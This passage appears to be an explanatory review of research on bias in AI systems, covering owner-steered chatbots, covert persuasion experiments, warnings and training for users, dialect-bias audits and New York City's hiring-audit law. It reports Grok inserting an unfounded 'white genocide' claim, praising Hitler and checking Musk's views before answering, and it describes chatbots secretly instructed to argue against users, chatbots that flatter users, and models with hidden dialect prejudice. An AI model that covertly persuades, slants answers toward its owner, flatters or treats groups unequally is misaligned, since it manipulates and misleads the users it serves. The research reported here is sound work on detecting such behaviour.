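Owners can also shape answers for reasons other than money. The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) recounts that in May 2025, Grok began bringing up an unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects like baseball and sinus treatments. Musk had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and against company policy. It promised to publish the instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

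Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, the social network that Musk also owns. xAI apologised and said a software update had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The same month, the Associated Press reported that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when asked for its opinion, the model looked up what the company or Musk had said to match their views. If that is right, an owner's views can reach users even if nobody instructs the model to repeat them.

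These cases involve both political slant, such as favouring a party or a policy, and bias against a social group, such as praising Hitler. The claim about South Africa was both political and racial. Users noticed these biases quickly because they were crude and public. They would have had much more trouble noticing an owner's mere preference for some sources or arguments over others.

A steered model can change people's minds. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy with a steered model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its position. It found no persuasive effect from unsteered models. Most such experiments, however, require participants to discuss politics, which they seldom do with chatbots otherwise.

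### How much can a hidden slant achieve?

Velez and colleagues tested covert influence in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service and recruited voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

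On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was just statistically significant, but about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect (0.034 against 0.36 standard deviations).

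Much of the gap arose because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, although the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who saw at least one mention, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, far below the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

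Some users sensed that something was wrong. People who had the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than people who had the ordinary one rated theirs (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and were a little less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it just as much. People could notice bias without resisting it, and this was even clearer in the open conversation. They thought the chatbot there was far more biased than one that talked about autumn, but it still changed their minds.

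The experiment also offers a rare test of trust's effect, because the researchers measured trust before the covert arguments began. The arguments had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who already trusted the service and 0.021 on those who didn't. We would expect this direction if trust made people easier to influence, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

The 1-point shift is not reassuring about social bias. A chatbot can work in an argument about basic income only when the conversation concerns money or work, but gender bias can enter any reference, story or school report it writes. Social bias can also do harm without changing anyone's opinions. Participants in the résumé experiment passed over candidates because they followed the recommendations, whatever they believed about race. The covert chatbot also always argued against the user's view, while much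 social bias matches what users already think.

### Does knowing the producer make users more alert?

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, varied what people read about ChatGPT before talking to it. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that its training data were skewed towards the political party they opposed. Others read a stronger version, which also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

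Without a message, participants' agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the message about training data and by 0.86 after the version with Altman, so the messages reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The details about Altman therefore added little, if anything, to the effect of the claim about the data. People who got the stronger message also wrote more and argued back more.

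The people who saw the message were more alert, but in this case that didn't help them, because ChatGPT's arguments supported the view that most economists hold. The message made people resist good arguments. It might have made them resist bad ones too, but the study didn't include any. In signal detection terms, suspicion raised people's threshold for accepting an argument, but we don't know whether it changed their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

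Knowing about a motive can put people on guard without making them trust AI less in general. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that companies and others can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in participants' political beliefs but didn't significantly reduce their trust in generative AI.

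Suspicion has less effect once people have made a choice. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and asked again, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade. It fell just as much among those who had seen "Sponsored" labels from the start, so they don't seem to have learned from the labels what they learned from the full explanation.

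None of these experiments concerned social bias. The nearest evidence is the study in which a company's sexist reputation made people as outraged by its algorithm as by a human who discriminated, but those participants already knew that the algorithm had discriminated. When users know an owner's politics, they can at least guess which way answers might lean. Someone who knows that Musk owns Grok has a reason to double-check what it says about South Africa. But knowing this doesn't help them tell whether Grok writes colder references for women, because a bias like that can come from the training data without serving anyone's interests.

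## Do warnings and training help users catch bias?

Warnings and training can make people less willing to accept an AI's answers without making them better at telling biased answers from fair ones. In one 2026 study, warnings didn't stop a biased writing assistant from changing people's opinions, but in another from the same year, they reduced the errors people picked up from a biased medical AI, though not consistently. Asking users to answer before they see the AI's advice has shown more promise, but very little of this research tested social bias.

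### Writing with a slanted assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues studied autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a sentence as someone types, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the work in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from the AI model GPT-3.5, which was instructed to slant them in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

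People who wrote with the slanted assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain the whole shift. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, but people who rejected every phrase in favour of testing were probably not the strongest supporters of testing to begin with.

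Few people noticed the slant in the AI's suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those with the slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions didn't change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

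### Checking a biased diagnosis

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, returned to the invented disease from their earlier experiments, this time adding warnings about the simulated AI, which was always wrong about one mix of dark and light cells. It gave 60 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and participants then classified 25 samples alone. The table shows how often they misclassified the mix that the AI got wrong. (The figures for experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.)

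| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
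| 3 | General warning, but no AI to help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. Experiment 1, with 175 students, gives only weak support for this advice, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did better than the group given no information, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

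A general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations" clearly reduced errors in experiment 2 (198 participants). In experiment 3 (243 participants), warned and unwarned people copied the AI's errors about equally often while they had its help. Even the warned group made eight times as many errors as people working alone.

After the researchers removed the AI in experiment 3, warned people no longer differed significantly from those who had never used it, but unwarned people did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from acquiring the AI's bias. The evidence is indirect because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. But the difference was in the same direction as in experiment 2, so the warning probably helped somewhat.

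The warning also seems to have made people more careful about the AI's wrong advice without making them reject more of its correct advice. In experiment 2, both groups misclassified only 1% to 2% of the samples on which the AI was right. But participants could see the cells for themselves, which made it easy to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Knowing that the AI made mistakes wasn't enough to keep people from copying them. In experiment 1, participants who read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true rate was 17%) but still copied the most errors. In experiment 2, 82% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, compared with 93% of those who had read the warning.

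### Why did one warning work better?

The two studies differed in so many ways that any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that users could check the diagnoses. A user warned that a medical AI makes mistakes can look at the cells again, but a user warned that an assistant is slanted on the death penalty has no correct opinion to compare their own with, so they can't tell how far to correct it.

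A warning might also work better if it specifies the error, but this doesn't explain the difference here, because none of the messages about the medical AI identified the samples it got wrong. Identifying them would presumably have prevented most of the errors. In hiring, a recruiter who read "this tool scores Turkish applicants 10% too low" would know what to correct, but one who read only "AI can be biased" would not.

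Users of the writing assistant also helped to produce the biased text. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's arguments fresh in their minds. The experiments weren't designed to test which explanation is right. But if any of them is, a warning about the AI may come too late, because the user already thinks of the argument as their own. This could also explain why a warning worked in Orchinik and Rand's study, where participants heard political arguments from a chatbot and didn't have to write any themselves.

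A teacher who edits a chatbot's school reports is more like the essay writers than the people diagnosing a disease. She helps write the final text, and she can't check whether the chatbot called one girl "hard-working" because of bias, so a general warning would probably do little for her. The same warning might help a recruiter who can check applicants' scores against their qualifications.

### Disclaimers and AI labels

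Most people encounter warnings about AI as a line of small print, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In a German experiment, 508 adults read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor. The researchers expected the disclaimer to weaken the machine heuristic. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or belief in what it wrote.

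One reason may be that people didn't take in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered it. They may also have had little faith in machines' objectivity to begin with. In a second experiment with 1,059 people, participants thought a human scientist was more objective than a chatbot that gave the same information. The chat was accurate in both experiments, so believing it less wouldn't have been an improvement.

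Disclaimers could even backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, and that they stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer. A disclaimer could plausibly raise trust by seeming honest, but the German experiment found no sign that its disclaimer did so.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that flatter their users. Labels that explained the flattery and its effects changed how people saw the AI, but none of the labels made people less susceptible to its advice. The paper suggests that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which a label doesn't change. As with the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment, a label may help people notice a bias without helping them act on it.

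Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, tested a label on socially biased statements. They asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some participants saw gender stereotypes produced by Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", mixed with well-established facts, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. Even without a label, participants rated the two differently, with a median of 3 for the stereotypes and 4 for the facts.

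Telling participants that AI had generated some of the statements didn't change their agreement with the stereotypes, but it did make them spend about 0.3 seconds longer on the facts, which people had written. The disclosure gave them a reason to be careful but didn't identify which statements came from AI. Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may scrutinise AI content less than human content, but the lack of change in agreement doesn't show that.

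### Explanations can hide bias or reduce it

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* that irrelevant explanations of how a system works can increase users' support for a biased model. They built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers need to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, which sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

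The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group saw each candidate's profile and was told little more than that computer scientists at a well-known university had made the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other scores, and the real exam results of similar candidates. All this information was true, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

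The people who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was using. The charts may have led people to assume that the model considered grades, which would make its predictions seem reasonable.

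Explanations that address bias directly may work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they worked alone, but the chart brought only a marginal improvement over the recommendations without it.

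The researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations, so participants can't have become fairer by detecting bias in them. Each chart used random numbers to show how biased the AI was. The charts may instead have reminded people to watch for their own prejudices, much as taking an implicit association test may have done in the résumé experiment. That reminder is useful, but a chart showing little bias would have reassured users who believed it, even though its numbers were random.

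### Answering before the machine does

Another approach is to have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this with trainee teachers in China. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI's advice was good in six and misleading in the other six. In one scenario, the misleading advice treated a pupil who rarely spoke as disengaged, although the pupil took notes and finished tasks.

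| Order | Fully agreed with misleading advice | Fully agreed with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answered before seeing the advice | 26% | 65% |
| Saw the advice first | 47% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the advice made people much less likely to end up with the misleading answer and had no significant effect on their use of good advice. Counting agreement with good advice as a hit and agreement with misleading advice as a false alarm gives a d′ of about 1.0 for those who answered first and 0.5 for those who saw the advice first. Answering first therefore made people better at telling good advice from bad, and somewhat less willing to follow advice in general. The study was too small to rule out a modest loss on good advice. A panel of experts decided which answers were right.

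The method may help less with social bias. If a user's first answer contains the same prejudice as the AI's, the AI will seem to confirm it. A teacher with no time to write her own reports first could note what she wants to say about each child, then compare the AI's draft with her notes. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Stating an opinion weeks earlier didn't protect participants in those experiments, so the notes probably need to be fresh.

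### Teaching people about AI

Lessons about AI can make people more suspicious of its answers without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of final-year school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce that share. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial, students who had read the text also ignored more of the correct advice.

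Urging people to be sceptical has had similar results. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. According to the German research centre TRR 318, calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their own questions. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask it, and half of these questions left out important details.

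Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% in the control group. They accepted good suggestions about as often as the control group (74.4% against 79.2%). The workshop's effect didn't differ significantly between good and poor suggestions, so the apparent improvement in telling them apart is uncertain. There was stronger evidence that workshop pupils had become better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But the school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

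Training people to spot AI-made images raises the same problem of false alarms. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, cite earlier training that made people nearly 20 percentage points better at recognising fake faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. They gave 32 US intelligence analysts a half-hour lesson with examples of real and fake images. Overall accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%, mostly because the analysts mistook fewer real images for fakes. All the analysts took the lesson between two rounds of the test, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

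Training can also make people more cautious about risky questions without putting them off safer ones. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed some of their 592 Australian participants an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask it risky questions (2.42 and 2.69 out of 5, against 3.12 without them) but didn't affect their willingness to ask safer ones. Both also lowered trust in ChatGPT, so a fall in trust doesn't necessarily mean people have become more cautious about every question. However, the study measured only what people said they would ask.

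None of these trials tested whether people could spot social bias. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) came closer, using interactive simulations to teach people about AI, including fairness and diversity. Quiz scores improved on three of the four topics, but someone can know that AI may be unfair and still miss a biased answer. People can notice some bias without training. In one case recorded in Talukdar and Salmani's survey, ChatGPT answered a health question with "As you are a Black male", although nobody had mentioned race.

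For less obvious bias, showing people the pattern across many outputs may help more. In *GLEaN* (2026), participants saw either portraits or tables that summarised many pictures from an image generator. Both groups reported gender bias in at least four of the five kinds of people depicted, which included criminals and white-collar workers. Afterwards, their trust in AI's outputs fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, and they were less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally. They had good reason to trust that image generator less, but the questions were about AI in general, so they may have become warier of fair systems too.

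## What can audits show that users cannot see?

An audit is a systematic test of many outputs to find out whether they differ by social group. It can reveal a bias too small for any one user to notice. But auditors need access to the system and must choose a standard for what counts as bias. New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but most employers that researchers checked had posted no audit, and some of the published audits relied on data that could not have revealed bias.

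### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a hiring tool repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman who are equally qualified. A fair tool would choose the man about half the time. If a biased tool chooses him in a share *p* of cases, an auditor needs to see roughly this many independent choices to detect the bias:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly flagging a fair tool to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a biased one. Both percentages are conventions that an auditor could change.

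| How often the tool chooses the man | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 90% | 10 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. A recruiter who recorded 30 choices by a tool that favoured men 60% of the time would have only about an 18% chance of getting a statistically significant result. Real recruiters would find the bias even harder to detect, because the applicants they compare are rarely equal and few recruiters keep such records.

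### Changing one thing at a time

Auditors can create equal applicants with a *paired test*:

1. Collect realistic inputs, such as 2,000 job applications.
2. Make two versions of each that differ only in a cue to social group, such as the applicant's name.
3. Submit both versions, several times if the system's answers vary.
4. Compare how often each version succeeds.

Suppose the tool gives both versions the same answer in 1,800 of the 2,000 pairs. In the other 200, it invites the man 120 times and the woman 80 times. Only those 200 pairs show which group the tool favours, and a split of 120 to 80 is unlikely to be chance. But the men's overall interview rate is only 2 percentage points higher than the women's, so a manager could use the tool for years without suspecting bias.

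The cue can also be a dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compares 2,019 tweets in African American English with their translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They never mentioned race, and they tried several wordings of the sentence because small changes can affect a model's answers.

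The results can be expressed as the average of this quantity over many pairs:

log (probability of the word after the African American version / probability after the standard version)

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the other, the natural log of the ratio would be about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the word more strongly with African American English.

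When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its top words for people who wrote in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the 12 model versions tested, these hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. A user who checked a chatbot for racism by asking its opinion of Black people would therefore have been wrongly reassured.

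The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendants were already guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. Real courts don't decide cases from a tweet, so these figures show that dialect affected the models' decisions, but not how large the effect would be in real use.

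Training on people's ratings seems to have improved what the models said openly about African Americans but had little effect on how they described speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received such training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models chose for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

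### Do newer models have the same bias?

Newer models also show dialect bias, although the strongest ones now available were not tested. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3.1-8B and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. All three rated the African American versions worse on average. The gap generally grew when a model rated both versions side by side, as a system that ranks job applicants might. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised differences grew by 52% on average.

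When the models rated each tweet separately, the largest gaps were for articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and the smallest was for determination. The models may partly have been grading how closely the writing followed standard English. That would still harm applicants who write in dialect, but it's different from assuming they are lazy.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were more positive when race was explicit, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues left the dialect in the tweets and added a label. A model could describe a group positively in general and still rate a labelled example of the group's speech negatively.

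An average can hide unfairness to individuals. If a model rates one African American tweet a point too high and another a point too low, the average difference is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring their direction. But this second measure also rises when a model's ratings are merely erratic, so auditors need both measures.

The bias was hard to remove even after the researchers found it. When they trained the LLaMA model to give both versions of a tweet the same score, the gap narrowed for some traits and widened for others.

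A paired test can also miss a bias by changing the wrong cue. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) analyzed more than 24,000 responses from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models responded differently when users stated their race or nationality than when users only implied it through dialect. An AI helped write the dialect prompts, so real speakers might get different responses. Still, auditors who test only stated identities can't assume that their findings apply to people who reveal their identity only through dialect.

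### Who controls access?

Outside auditors usually query a system many times and draw conclusions from its answers, according to a definition in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). They don't need the company's help, but they depend on what it lets customers see. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4's word probabilities, so Hofmann and colleagues often couldn't get them for all the words they wanted.

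Obermeyer and colleagues needed the patients' health records to find the bias in the hospital risk score, because queries alone would not have exposed it. The algorithm didn't use race, so a paired test that changed only a patient's race would have found no difference.

Users can contribute observations that experts wouldn't think to collect. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), by Shen and colleagues, argues that people can discover harmful behaviour in algorithms through ordinary use, regardless of their technical knowledge, and that they sometimes find problems that organised audits miss. Pooling users' observations also makes bias easier to detect. If 40 users each contribute five paired comparisons, the combined 200 are enough to detect a tool that favours men 60% of the time.

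But this works only if people report every comparison. Most people are more likely to post a shocking answer than a dull one, so 200 screenshots on social media may show that a bias exists but not how common it is. Users who join in because they already suspect the system may also test it in unusual ways.

Researchers have built tools to make this kind of auditing more systematic. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a workflow and a system for both users and AI developers. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents that suggest prompts, point out possible failures and draft reports. Users control much of the testing, but another agent combines the findings from many sessions for the company's staff, who decide which ones deserve attention and what happens next. Auditors could also rely too much on the agents by looking only for the failures the agents suggest.

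A company that tests its own system has the best access, because it can examine the training data, the records of past use and versions that it hasn't released. Amazon, for example, found the bias in its own recruiting tool. But the company chooses which groups to compare, which standard to apply and whether to tell anyone, so outsiders can't know whether it found no bias or never looked for it.

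### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 tries to solve this problem by requiring employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions to get an independent audit of the tool every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. But most employers rent their tools. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the underlying model or training data.

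The audits centre on the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the women's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

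The ratio does not account for sample size. It is 0.6 if a tool selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, a difference that could easily be chance. It is also 0.6 if the tool selects 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, which would be very strong evidence that the rates differ. Even then, the auditor would have to find out whether the applicants were equally qualified.

Many tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to men. The two shares are equal, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but an employer that interviews the top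 20 will interview no women.

People who sell audits have criticised the law too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out these audits, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists the data, the groups covered and the choice of measures among the law's problems. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes auditors who added checks of governance and risk because they thought numbers alone were not enough.

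*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process. This matters because biased people can still hire unfairly with a fair tool.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count of 19 audits in the law's first six months.

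The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a different conclusion. Two companies could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether they are covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

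Employers also have a reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single violation. A lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost much more. Employers with good results therefore have more reason to post them, which may partly explain why early audits looked so favourable. Nearly all of those the students found reported ratios above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 audits published by November 2024. They found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. They also report that 96% of the individual ratios in the earlier collection exceeded 0.8. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. For example, if an audit contains 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of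 being below 0.8, it has about a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. The ratios within a real audit aren't independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

The low ratios appeared when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, but not when they compared men and women overall. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so results for Native Hawaiians and American Indians were often missing.

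Missing information about applicants was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *A* known members of a group applied, the tool selected *a* of them, and *x* applicants of unknown background might all belong to the group, then:

*a* / (*A* + *x*) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (*a* + *x*) / (*A* + *x*)

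Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.27.

By this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Either way, a published ratio above 0.8 can be less certain than it looks.

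Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an audit can include few or none of the employer's own applicants. Auditors may also use artificial test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In one case, the auditor used a program that assigned random scores to imaginary applicants. Any disparity in those scores would have been due to chance, so they couldn't show how the actual tool treated anyone.

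### Who checks the audits?

In 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who reviews how public agencies perform, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

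Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. (Their company, DCI, sells these audits.) The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints.

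A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants see only their own result and many don't know that a tool scored them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of the agency at the time told the city council that the agency hadn't received many complaints, wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the law passed.

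Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Rules elsewhere

The EU's AI Act treats AI for hiring, credit scoring and several other sensitive uses as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. In most cases they will assess their own compliance, so the Act relies heavily on companies' own tests. An amendment in 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime. The EU's Digital Services Act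 already requires very large online platforms to undergo audits, but these check compliance with that law rather than test every answer for bias.

A notice that an employer uses AI in employment decisions doesn't alone tell applicants whether the tool treated their group fairly. Since January 2026, Illinois has required such notices and banned discriminatory uses, National Law Review (2026) reports. Connecticut has passed a broader AI law.

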